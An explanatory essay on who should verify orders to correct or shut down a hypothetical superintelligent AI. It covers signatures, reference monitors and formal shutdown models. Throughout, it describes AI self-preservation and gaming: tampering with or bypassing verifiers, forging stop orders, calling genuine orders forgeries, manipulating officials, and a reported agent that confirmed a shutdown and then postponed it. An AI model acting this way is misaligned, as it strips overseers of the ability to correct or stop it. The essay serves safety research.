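# Who verifies an order to correct or shut down a superintelligent AI

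## What has to be checked when humans order an AI to stop

A superintelligent AI outperforms people at practically every kind of mental work, from engineering to persuasion. A steward is a superintelligent AI that people have entrusted with running or protecting much of civilization, for example its power grids, medicine supply and defences. No AI has this role today.

People who appointed an AI steward would have good reasons to keep the power to change, pause or dissolve it. Its builders may have given it slightly wrong goals and may find out only years later. What people want from it may change, or it may turn out to be bad at part of the work. A correction order is an instruction from authorized humans to change, pause or shut down the AI, and the issuer is the person or body entitled to give one.

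If the steward stopped for anyone who sent the right words, anyone who learned those words could misuse them. A thief could want the steward to stop guarding something for an hour, and a rival state could want it shut down permanently. A usurper might prefer to forge an order that changes the steward to make it work for him. So a verifier has to decide whether an order is genuine and should take effect. The verifier may be a clerk, a committee, a chip or a program.

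An AI that is ordered to stop has a stake in whether the order passes verification. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) illustrates a common worry with a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee while it is off, so disabling the off switch becomes a subgoal. The same reasoning applies to a steward whose objective is to protect a civilization, and it is the main reason to doubt self-checking, where the AI that an order targets also runs the verifier.

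### One order in five stages

On June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Although neither model was a steward, the letter went through the same five stages as any correction order: an issuer, a channel, a verifier, an actuator (the part that carries the order out) and some confirmation that it took effect.

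The issuer was a government department citing national-security powers, and even its entitlement to give the order was open to argument. Rozenshtein judged the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. An issuer that is entitled to give an order can also be mistaken. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that people have to decide when to pull the lever, perhaps before they have all the information. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation described the opposite failure to Hall, in which an organization has a working switch but never uses it because a shutdown would lose it money and market position. A steward could also steer officials if they learn most of what they know about the world from it. By choosing what to tell them, it could bring about a genuine order or prevent one.

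A channel can lose, delay or alter an order, or deliver one from an unauthorized sender. In August 2023 somebody broadcast emergency-stop signals to trains in Poland, and the trains stopped because the radio system could not authenticate the command, according to *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023). The signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (Radio Poland, 2023). *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (Notes from Poland, 2023) reports that police arrested two men, one of them a police officer. American trains have a related weakness in the radio link between their two ends. *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (CISA, 2025) warns that a forged brake command could halt a train suddenly or make its brakes fail, though CISA, the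 US cybersecurity agency, knew of no case in which anyone had done it. If a machine stops only when a message arrives, anyone who jams the channel can keep it running. Some designs therefore require the machine to receive a regular signed permit to keep going.

In June, Anthropic's own staff and lawyers presumably verified the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter, which gave outsiders another way to verify it. A verifier can make an honest mistake, either by accepting a false order or by rejecting a genuine one. Somebody can also tamper with the verification by changing the verifier, its inputs or its output.

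The letter concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. With other systems, it may be hard to find out who controls the shutdown mechanism. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that the party with technical control need not be the AI's developer or owner, and that the available actions range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a whole data centre. Vermeer thought a local cutoff trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one close to impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives some of the reasons, including that an activity may run across several systems and organizations and that essential services may depend on it. All of this would be true of a steward by design. A steward might also start up other powerful systems before it was shut down.

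After ordering an AI to stop, people have to confirm that it has stopped. Confirmation failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, when a relief valve opened as it should and then stuck open, so that the reactor lost coolant. The President's Commission on the accident found that the light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. IChemE's *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the missing position indicator among the root causes. NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records that the US nuclear regulator afterwards required plants to show the valve's position in the control room. For a data centre, the equivalent is to check the building instead of the command log. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests measuring its power draw,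 imaging its heat, or putting cameras and inspectors inside. These checks are useful only if the results reach people by a route that the steward doesn't run.

Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. An order to switch an AI back on needs the same scrutiny as an order to stop it, because a forged restart order would undo the stop.

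### Four questions in one

"Is this order valid?" runs together four questions that need different evidence:

- Who sent it?
- Is the message unaltered and current, or has somebody edited it or dug it out of last year's files?
- Was the sender informed and free, or did somebody deceive, threaten or bribe them?
- Did the machines actually stop?

An order can pass any three of these checks and fail the fourth. For example, a minister held at gunpoint can send an authentic, up-to-date order that the operators promptly obey. The word "verify" adds to the confusion because people use it for different checks. When Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official must settle before ordering a shutdown, they include how anyone will verify the intervention, which seems to mean checking that it worked. A cryptographer who verifies an order is checking where it came from. Cryptography can help a great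 deal in checking the sender and the message, but it can't check the sender's state of mind or the state of the machines.

### Missed stops and false stops

A missed stop is a genuine order to stop that the verifier rejects or that nobody carries out. A false stop is a shutdown that happens without an order from anyone entitled to give one, like the ones in Poland. Measures that prevent one of these errors tend to cause the other.

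Making a stop order harder to forge can also make it harder to issue. To take invented numbers, suppose an order needs one official's signature, the official is out of reach in 5% of emergencies, and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing the signing key. If the order needs two officials' signatures and these chances are independent, the thief's chance falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, but the chance that at least one official is out of reach rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If either signature is enough, missed stops fall to 0.25%, but the thief's chance nearly doubles, to 1.99%. The best rule depends on how much harm each error would do. With a steward, both could be terrible, because hospitals may lose power after a false stop and there may be no second chance after a missed one.

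Current AI agents show the same pattern. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) took recordings of agents doing computing tasks, inserted a shutdown request partway through, and recorded how seven models responded. In one version, the request was plain text with nothing to prove its origin. The study also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. The right response to these is to ignore them.

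| Model | Did not stop on a genuine request | Stopped on a planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Models that resisted planted requests also tended to ignore genuine ones, though DeepSeek did tolerably on both. The model that never fell for a planted request ignored almost half of the genuine ones, and the model that fell for most of the planted requests was among the most obedient to genuine ones. However, each model received only 32 planted requests, all in the same wording, whereas the genuine requests used six wordings.

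Better evidence eases the trade-off. When the agents could ask for a signature check, failures to stop on the same set of tasks fell from 47.5% to 11.7% for Qwen, from 29.1% to 3.9% for Kimi and from 23% to zero for Fable 5, though DeepSeek's rate rose slightly, to 8.5%. But the agents didn't always stop after the check confirmed a request. In further tests, built on real developers' sessions, the models failed to stop only 1.4% of the time, and 60.8% of those failures came after confirmation. On another task, Kimi confirmed a shutdown request and then put it off because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

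### What a digital signature proves

The signature check in those tests is the standard way to establish who sent a message. The sender has two matching numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The sender signs messages with the private key, and others can use the public key to check the signatures but not to make them.

RSA, one of the methods that the US standards institute approves in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), works on a scale small enough for pencil and paper. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key the pair (33, 7). To sign the number 4, the sender raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

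4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16.

The signature is 16. The receiver raises it to the 3rd power and again divides by 33:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4.

The result matches the message, so the signature passes. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. In practice the sender signs a digest, a short fingerprint that a standard procedure computes from the full message. If somebody changes "pause" to "continue", the digest changes and the check fails.

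A valid signature shows the receiver that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the signer is the issuer. NIST points out that anyone can generate a consistent pair of keys, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, so the receiver also needs trustworthy evidence of whose public key it is. Even with that evidence, a message signed by a thief with the real private key passes every test. NIST also says that following the standard doesn't make a system secure, and that it doesn't expect these algorithms to survive an attack by a large quantum computer.

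An old order also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker can reuse it without forging anything. NIST's *replay attack* entry describes this as capturing authentication information and sending it again. For example, an attacker could record an order to shut down for maintenance and transmit it a year later. The usual remedy is to include something in each order that won't recur, such as a fresh random number, a timestamp or a sequence number, all of which NIST lists in its glossary. The verifier then needs a correct clock or a memory of the orders it has already seen, and an attacker can target those instead.

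### The verdict is one bit

The diagram in the first edition of NIST's signature standard ends in one of two results, "Yes - Signature Verified" or "No - Signature Verification Failed". However good the mathematics is, some computer has to produce this one-bit result and pass it on, and whoever controls that computer controls the result.

A simple shutdown program might cut the power whenever it receives a stop order with a valid signature. An attacker who wants to forge an order from outside must steal the private key or break the cryptography. An attacker who can edit the program has easier options. He can replace the issuer's public key with his own, so that the program rejects genuine orders and accepts his. According to NIST's standard, the public key "need not be kept secret, but its integrity must be maintained". He can also set the clock forward so that new orders look expired, rewrite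 the rule to reject every order, or leave the check intact and disconnect the wire to the breaker.

Anyone can use the public key to repeat the check on another machine, so people could prove that the steward had rejected a genuine order. This is only a partial defence, because the proof would be valuable evidence but wouldn't turn anything off.

### Anderson's three requirements

Computer security researchers faced this problem in 1972, when a panel working for the US Air Force studied computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The panel warned of malicious users who already had legitimate access and could write programs to subvert the mechanism meant to restrain them. A steward would be in the same position, because it would work inside the systems meant to contain it.

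*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's answer, the reference monitor. This mechanism stands between programs and everything they might use, and checks each attempted use against a list of what an outside authority has allowed. It must meet three requirements.

- It must be tamperproof. If a user can alter the mechanism, its verdicts mean nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the other two requirements.
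- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Every arrangement in the following sections is judged by these standards. The rule about skipping the verifier is stricter than it looks, because a steward that can act without going through the verifier counts as part of it. That steward would have to be simple enough for people to analyse completely, which a superintelligence is not.

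Anderson tried the requirements on a working product, a Honeywell computer with an operating system called GCOS III. The hardware did confine each user's program to its own memory. Most of GCOS III, however, ran in a mode that suspended this check, so the system didn't always invoke it. One could reply that GCOS III was itself the monitor, but it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, far too many to analyse, and attackers had already broken it in exercises. Nor did Anderson accept a failed attack as proof of safety. If a team of hired intruders finds no way in, he wrote, the state of the system is simply unknown. (None of the teams he knew of had failed.)

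Anderson listed the concept's limits. It assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that guards and locks protect the equipment, that the communication lines are safe and that the hardware works. For an AI steward, a verifier is independent if the AI cannot alter it, bypass it, impersonate it or feed it false information. Anderson's first two requirements cover altering and bypassing, and his third lets people know that the first two are met. He assumed protection against impersonation and false information, but a superintelligent steward that ran the communication lines would be well placed to attempt both.

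## A steward that checks its own orders

In the simplest design, the steward receives an order directly, checks that it is genuine, and then obeys it. This design needs no extra hardware or staff. It works well if the steward is faithful, meaning that it would obey any genuine correction order, even one to abandon everything it was working on.

An unfaithful steward would refuse a genuine order when obeying would interfere with its goals. The check doesn't protect people from this steward, because the same machine that would refuse the order also decides whether it is genuine.

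| Steward | A forged order arrives | A genuine order arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, no check | Stops by mistake | Stops |
| Faithful, checks orders itself | Rejects it | Stops |
| Unfaithful, no check | Does what suits it | Refuses |
| Unfaithful, checks orders itself | Does what suits it | Refuses, and reports a forgery |

So self-checking helps only against outsiders, and only if the steward is already trustworthy. It may do harm if the steward is unfaithful, because the steward could disguise a refusal by reporting "I could not authenticate this order." An open refusal would alarm everyone, but a faithful steward would make the same report after a real forgery, so officials could lose days looking for a fault in their keys.

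### Fifty passed drills

Officials might try to find out which kind of steward they have by sending it practice shutdown orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they start out thinking there is a 10% chance that it is unfaithful, and that both kinds of steward pass a drill 99% of the time. Either kind then has a chance of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, of passing fifty drills in a row. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a steward with fifty passes is unfaithful is:

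(0.1 × 0.605) / (0.1 × 0.605 + 0.9 × 0.605) = 0.1

The 0.605 cancels out, which leaves the officials where they started. A thousand passed drills wouldn't move the figure either.

An unfaithful steward would pass because obeying in a drill would hinder it almost not at all, while refusing would expose it. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) called the general pattern a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. The AI needn't have been pretending. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, but later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Tests before that point would not find a plan to turn on the sponsor, because the AI would not have formed one yet.

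Officials could learn something from drills if unfaithful stewards failed them a little more often. If unfaithful stewards passed 95% of the time, fifty passes would bring the 10% down to about 1.4%. But this probably requires drills that the steward can't tell from real orders. *The "big red button" is too late* (2018) proposes a layer beneath the AI that tests the AI's decisions in a simulated world. A steward that ran the hospitals would be hard to fool this way, since it would know whether anyone had fuelled the backup generators. Drills are still worth holding because they expose dead batteries and broken relays.

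An inspection can do better if it examines something other than good behaviour, such as the steward's internal workings. Suppose outside inspectors who do this catch 80% of unfaithful stewards and wrongly flag 5% of faithful ones. If 100 of 1,000 stewards are unfaithful, 20 of those will pass, along with 855 of the 900 faithful ones. The chance that a passing steward is unfaithful is therefore 20 in 875, or about 2.3%. For a flagged steward, the chance is 80 in 125, or 64%.

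The inspection works because the two kinds of steward pass it at different rates, and it stops working if the steward can influence what the inspectors find. Bostrom suggests that an AI might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure draw a false lesson from it and trust the AI's successor more.

### Tampering, misjudgment and capture

When a steward checks the orders it receives, the check can fail in three ways that look alike from outside. In each case, people send an order and the steward reports that it is invalid.

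The first is deliberate tampering. An engineer might hope to prevent it by writing the check as ordinary code that leaves the steward no discretion. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an AI that can edit its own source code and finds the lines that would replace its goal when someone presses a button. By the standards of its present goal, the best thing to do with those lines is to delete them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a real AI might not consist of legible code, in which case it would have to thwart the mechanism some other way. It could also leave the mechanism alone and manipulate the people who press the button, or its own sensors. (The formal models in the next section work out when an AI gains by doing so.)

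The second is honest misjudgment. Suppose officials order a shutdown during an epidemic, and every signature is valid. The steward believes that stopping will delay medicines and kill patients. Because it knows the officials care about patients, it concludes that somebody must have deceived them or stolen their keys. It could be right. But if the steward is wrong about the medicines, and the officials are trying to correct that error, their order will look just as senseless to it.

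This kind of refusal has a respectable line of thought behind it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't help him. Yudkowsky thought that among humans, Fred's choice should stand if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. He didn't think this rule could simply be applied to a machine with a genie's powers, since a genie that warned Fred and then granted him a fatal wish would not be helping him either. An AI that reasons this way about a shutdown order may decide that obeying it would not give people what they actually want.

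As a precaution in Yudkowsky's design, if people's wishes are too chaotic to work out, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. A steward could follow a similar rule and stop whenever it was unsure about an order, though this would cause more false stops. The rule wouldn't help if the steward was confident but wrong.

In the third case, an attacker has captured the steward, perhaps by altering its goals or its list of authorized people. Because the steward checks its own orders, the attacker also controls the verifier. The steward may then fully obey the wrong person. It would reject the rightful issuers as impostors and might sincerely believe that they were.

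### Fully updated deference

One proposal is to give the AI its own reason to accept correction. Stuart Russell's group at the Center for Human-Compatible AI would build AIs that aim to satisfy people's preferences but start out unsure what those are. If somebody reaches for the off switch, the AI learns that it was probably doing something wrong. The objection to this plan is called fully updated deference, and Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it using an example about office supplies.

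An AI has three equally likely theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts on the blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and lunges for the switch. That rules out blue. Suppose the right product is worth 1 to the AI and the wrong one nothing, and that people left to themselves would achieve 0.7 by the AI's standards (another invented number). Its main options are:

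- Guess between red paperclips and yellow staples, which is worth 0.5 on average.
- Let the programmer switch it off, which is worth 0.7.
- Stay on, find out which theory is right, and then act on it, which is worth nearly 1.

An AI that is unsure what people want does better by switching off than by guessing, as Russell's group intended, but it does better still by staying on to learn more. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason left to defer to people, and it can foresee this and resist shutdown now. If the AI is choosing between paperclips and staples and people in fact want neither, learning more only helps it get details such as the colour right on a product they don't want.

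Russell replied to Astral Codex Ten that the AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its builders had given the right one a probability of zero at the start. He added that an AI whose goal was off by 0.1% would probably still do far better for people than they could do on their own. Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't need to be certain, because it will stop deferring once it no longer expects to learn enough to make deferring worthwhile. He thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to state would have led it far from human values by then. The blog did not take a side, and identified the main disagreement as whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that could not be corrected.

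People may not need to settle the disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky to choose a verifier. If Russell is right, they will seldom need to overrule the steward, and they lose little by having an outside verifier. If Yudkowsky is right, they will badly need an outside verifier, and they won't be able to learn this from the steward's own assurances.

### What the steward could see that a committee could not

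A superintelligence might well judge better than any human body whether the sender of an order is informed and free. It might be able to tell that a minister had signed an order at gunpoint, which a digital signature can't show. It could notice the strain in his voice, a payment to his brother, or a shadow that shows a video call was faked with AI. It could also compare the order with everything he had said in the past ten years, and do all this before a human committee could meet.

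A simple outside switch, by contrast, works for anyone who gets hold of it, as the false stop signals on Polish trains showed. Human control also doesn't guarantee that the right humans have it. GARP, an association of risk managers, published a warning in August 2026 that a dictatorship can keep people fully in command of an AI that censors speech and identifies dissenters exactly as designed. A steward with the power to refuse might be the last obstacle to such a regime. Yudkowsky himself advised AI programmers in 2004 never to act without giving "some humane higher intelligence a veto".

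It might also be possible to remove the steward's stake in the outcome. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose AIs whose overriding objective is to empower designated humans to guide, correct and control them. A corrigible AI accepts correction without resisting it or manipulating the people who give it. Most earlier proposals added corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal, such as curing cancer, and that goal gave the AI a reason to get around the constraint. An AI whose only goal is corrigibility doesn't have that reason to resist correction.

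These are good arguments for consulting the steward, but I don't think they justify letting it decide.

A steward that can spot a forged order may not report honestly on what it finds. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a forum post, points out that even a permanently misaligned AI would try to learn what people want, because knowing this is useful to it. Such a steward could know that an order was genuine and still call it a forgery. A machine that can detect any deepfake can presumably also make one, and could show the committee a convincing fake video of the minister under duress.

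In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms called his own plan "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing down AI development would be much wiser. Almost no empirical work had followed from the plan by then. Even if the training worked, the steward would have to recognize its designated humans, and it would cooperate fully with an attacker who got onto the list of those humans.

Somebody could seize the switch, but one way to reduce that risk without involving the steward is to split the key among several people. The danger also depends on what the switch does. Yudkowsky's rule for programmers was "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". A thief with an off switch can only stop the steward, but one who can change its goals could make it work for him, so an order to change its goals should need more proof than an order to shut down.

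The dictator is the hardest case. A steward with a veto might refuse to serve him, but it might also refuse an elected government that it had misjudged. It would give the same explanation both times, and people could not overrule it when the explanation was false.

### Advice without a veto

Officials can get much of the benefit of the steward's judgment by splitting the roles, so that it may comment on an order but can't block it. One version would go like this:

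1. The order goes to an outside verifier, which checks the signature and the date. The steward gets a copy.
2. For a fixed time, say an hour, the steward may give the issuers and a second human body its reasons for thinking the order forged or coerced.
3. Those people may cancel the order with their own signatures.
4. If nobody cancels it, the verifier triggers the actuator when the hour is up. The steward can't extend the hour.

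A superintelligence trying to prevent a shutdown could do a lot in an hour. Officials could instead cut off its access to the systems it controls before hearing its objections, as long as hospitals and power grids could run without it in the meantime.

Some commercial products already take the decision away from the AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs to work, and the company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This wouldn't be enough to stop a steward that ran the credential system, since it could issue itself new credentials.

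Advice from an untrustworthy source can still be useful. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, makes this point about oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. But officials should heavily discount a steward's alarm about a stop order. Suppose that 5% of stop orders are forged, and that a faithful steward raises the alarm on 90% of the forgeries and 1% of the genuine orders. If officials knew that the steward was faithful, an alarm would mean an 83% chance of forgery. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the steward is unfaithful and would raise the alarm on every stop order. Out of 10,000 orders, it would on average raise 455 alarms about forgeries and about 1,036 about genuine orders, so the chance of forgery after an alarm falls to 31%. An alarm would then justify telephoning the minister to check the order, but not ignoring him.

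The remaining danger is that a superintelligent steward might talk the officials who issue its orders into cancelling every genuine one, which would give it a veto in practice. Officials could limit it to short claims that they can check against records it doesn't keep, such as "this key was reported stolen on Tuesday". They would then miss some true warnings that are too subtle to express as short, checkable claims.

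### Who checks the verifier?

An outside verifier can be faulty or corrupt too. If officials appoint an inspector to check it, someone has to vouch for the inspector, and so on. If the steward does the vouching at any point in that chain, it is again checking its own orders, only indirectly.

Yudkowsky faced a version of this problem in 2004. He wanted an AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act on it. As a last safeguard, he suggested that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and return one bit, yes or no. The AI would go ahead only if the Judge said yes. Because the Judge could only accept or refuse the outcome, he couldn't shape the future to his own taste. Yudkowsky would also limit the programmers to about three tries at a starting design, which he counted as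 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3).

He also said a Last Judge would be "nontrivial to set up safely". If the AI prepares the preview, it controls what the Judge sees. A good future might also horrify the Judge, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. And the Judge's work ends when the AI is set irrevocably in motion, but people living with a steward need to be able to say no for as long as it runs.

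Yudkowsky expected that an AI might eventually take over the checking, but only after the programmers had verified that it checks significantly better than they do. They would have to verify this without relying on the AI's word, so the chain of verification has to end in something people can judge for themselves.

The chain of checks could end in a part simple enough to inspect completely, which was Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor. A program that checks an order's signature against a public key and its date against a clock can be short enough for several teams to read every line. Small proof checkers in mathematics use the same idea.

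It could also end in several parts that don't fail together. The inspection lowered the chance of an unfaithful steward from 10% to 2.3%. If a second team also inspects the stewards and its errors are independent of the first team's, 4 of the 100 unfaithful stewards and about 812 of the 900 faithful ones pass both inspections, and the chance falls to 0.5%. If the second team uses the same methods and makes the same mistakes, the chance stays at 2.3%. A steward that supplied both teams' instruments might get past both every time.

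Officials would probably need both kinds of ending, because no short program can determine whether a minister is acting under threat. That judgment requires people who know him and can reach him without going through the steward.

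## The shutdown button in formal models

An unfaithful steward has a motive, weak or strong, to interfere with an order to stop. Several researchers have used small mathematical models to calculate when an AI would gain by interfering. In these models, the AI chooses whatever gives it the best expected result, and somebody may press a button to stop it. The models leave out nearly everything about a real steward, but they help with designing verifiers because they show when an AI would do best by blocking an order, forging one, or steering the people who issue it.

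*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines someone in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The AI could still betray people if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, and Armstrong thought this extra step would make betrayal only slightly harder for a very intelligent AI. The explosives are the actuator, the person is the issuer, and the detonator is both the channel and the verifier, since any press counts as genuine. Armstrong's remedy was to make the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would have no reason to take control of any of them.

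### Two goals and one button

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) developed the idea further in *Corrigibility*. They required a corrigible AI to accept correction without resistance or manipulation. It must also tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tell the programmers. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, so any new AI it builds must be corrigible too.

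They then looked for a goal that would make an AI behave this way. In their model, the AI acts, the programmers either press a button or don't, and the AI acts again. The AI has a utility function, a rule that scores every course of events, and it picks the action with the highest expected score. The programmers write two of these functions. The normal score, N, measures how well the AI does its ordinary task, though the programmers may have made mistakes in writing this function. The shutdown score, S, measures how well the AI shuts down. The obvious way to combine them is to use S if the programmers press the button and N if they don't.

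Take a steward that gets 10 for finishing its task and 1 for shutting down (these numbers are invented). It expects a press with probability 0.3, and tampering with the verifier would cost it 0.5. If it leaves the verifier alone, it can expect:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3

If it blocks every order, it gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so it blocks them.

The programmers might respond by making shutdown more attractive. If shutting down scores 12, leaving the verifier alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6. But the steward can now get 12 − 0.5 = 11.5 by forging a stop order, so it forges one. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that an AI will give up some of its score to prevent a press if S is too low, or to cause one if S is too high. They add that an AI that couldn't reach its own button might do harm on purpose until the programmers pressed it.

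With these numbers, the steward leaves the verifier alone if shutting down scores between about 8.3 and 10.7. This safe range shrinks as tampering takes less effort, and when tampering lowers the steward's score by only 0.05, the range runs from about 9.8 to 10.1. A superintelligence would presumably find tampering easy. The range also moves whenever the steward's prospects change. Suppose the programmers set the shutdown score at 10, and the steward then discovers that its task is worth 12. Leaving the verifier alone now scores 11.4 and blocking it scores 11.5, so the steward blocks it.

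### Utility indifference

Since no fixed score stays right for long, Soares and colleagues adapted a technique of Armstrong's that recalculates it. If somebody presses the button, the AI's score is S plus a correction term, f:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

Here a is the AI's first action, and E is the average score it expects, given that action and whether the button is pressed. The first part of the formula adds the score the AI would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second part subtracts the score it expects from shutting down.

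For the steward that scores 10 for its task and 1 for shutting down, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9. It gets 10 if nobody presses the button and 1 + 9 = 10 if somebody does. Blocking or forging an order would lower its score by 0.5, to 9.5 in either case, so it does neither. The formula works only if both outcomes stay possible, however unlikely one of them becomes. If shutting down scores 12, the correction becomes −2 and the results are the same. The AI also still obeys, because its first action has already fixed f by the time the button is pressed, and it can then improve its score only by shutting down properly.

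But a steward that doesn't care about the button won't maintain it. Suppose a relay in the verifier is wearing out, and repairing it would lower the steward's utility by 0.1. Without the repair, a stop order will fail, and the programmers have set S at −100 for a failed shutdown. If the steward makes the repair, it gets 9.9 whether or not anybody presses the button. If it doesn't, the correction rises to 10 − (−100) = 110, which cancels the −100 and leaves it with 10, so it lets the relay fail. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the saving and however great the damage to the shutdown. In their example, an AI writing control software for heavy construction machines won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt on command.

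An indifferent steward therefore could not be relied on to maintain its own verifier, even though it would have no wish to attack it. Someone else would have to test and replace the relays.

Indifference also fails when a button press is correlated with how well the task is going, a case the example above left out. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the AI only watches the coin, it gets 5 on average. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the average score without a press is 10, and the correction term gives the AI the same 10 on tails. The AI builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5. By the same logic, a steward might forge a stop order every time one of its projects failed.

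The reverse case is worse. Suppose the arm already exists and presses the button on heads. The button then stays unpressed only on tails, so the AI's expected payoff is 0, and it can raise this to 5 by removing the arm. Suppose instead that officials control the button, and they tend to stop the AI just when it thinks things are going very well, because its idea of "well" is mistaken. This is when they most need the button, but Soares and colleagues conclude that the AI would have an incentive to modify the officials.

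They thought that a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the problem with the coin, but that the neglect of repairs was closely tied to how the method works. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the goal as an AI that wants to preserve its switch, even when it can modify itself, and doesn't want to cause or prevent a press, but the correction term doesn't make the AI want to preserve anything.

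### Three theorems about patient agents

These calculations concern AIs that maximize expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reached similar conclusions from weaker assumptions about an AI's preferences. The AI in his model can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed.

His first theorem shows that, under six conditions, an AI that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. For example, the AI must think at least one step ahead, must prefer a better chance of the outcome it likes, and must not object to tampering in itself. The setting also assumes that tampering uses up no resources.

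The second theorem suggests that a useful AI will usually have a preference about the button. Thornley imagines an AI that can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it doesn't care whether it finds 3 facts in a short run or 3 in a long one. Then it must prefer 4 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one, and 3 in a short run to 2 in a long one. So of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most 6, and in the other 30 or more it cares whether somebody cuts the run short. This holds if the AI can rank any two options, ranks them consistently, and doesn't change its ranking when other options become available.

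The third theorem drops the assumption that the AI can tamper without giving anything up. Suppose the AI would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which takes only modest patience, and sees no value in an extra day of running if it finds nothing that day. It then prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down. So it will give up today's 50 facts if it can use the time to prevent tomorrow's shutdown. A more patient AI will give up more.

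An AI steward would have to be very patient, because much of what a civilization needs, such as sea walls and new vaccines, takes years to bring benefits. By Thornley's argument, the same patience may make the AI willing to spend years looking for a way around its verifier.

Developers could try to train an AI to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that this would give real assurance. The AI might learn to avoid only the methods it met in training, and many others exist, such as misleading people with arguments, making threats, recruiting other AIs, or building a decoy button for people to press. Its dislike might also be too weak to hold when the AI found a larger opportunity than any it had met before.

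An AI that breaks one of the theorems' conditions might avoid the problem they describe. It could be impatient, but that would make it less useful. It could also have what Thornley calls preferential gaps. For example, it might have no preference between a short run and a long run with 3 facts each, and still have none if either run had one more fact. Thornley was exploring this approach, but in his first look he found no condition that developers could clearly train a useful AI to break and whose violation would clearly keep the AI safe to shut down.

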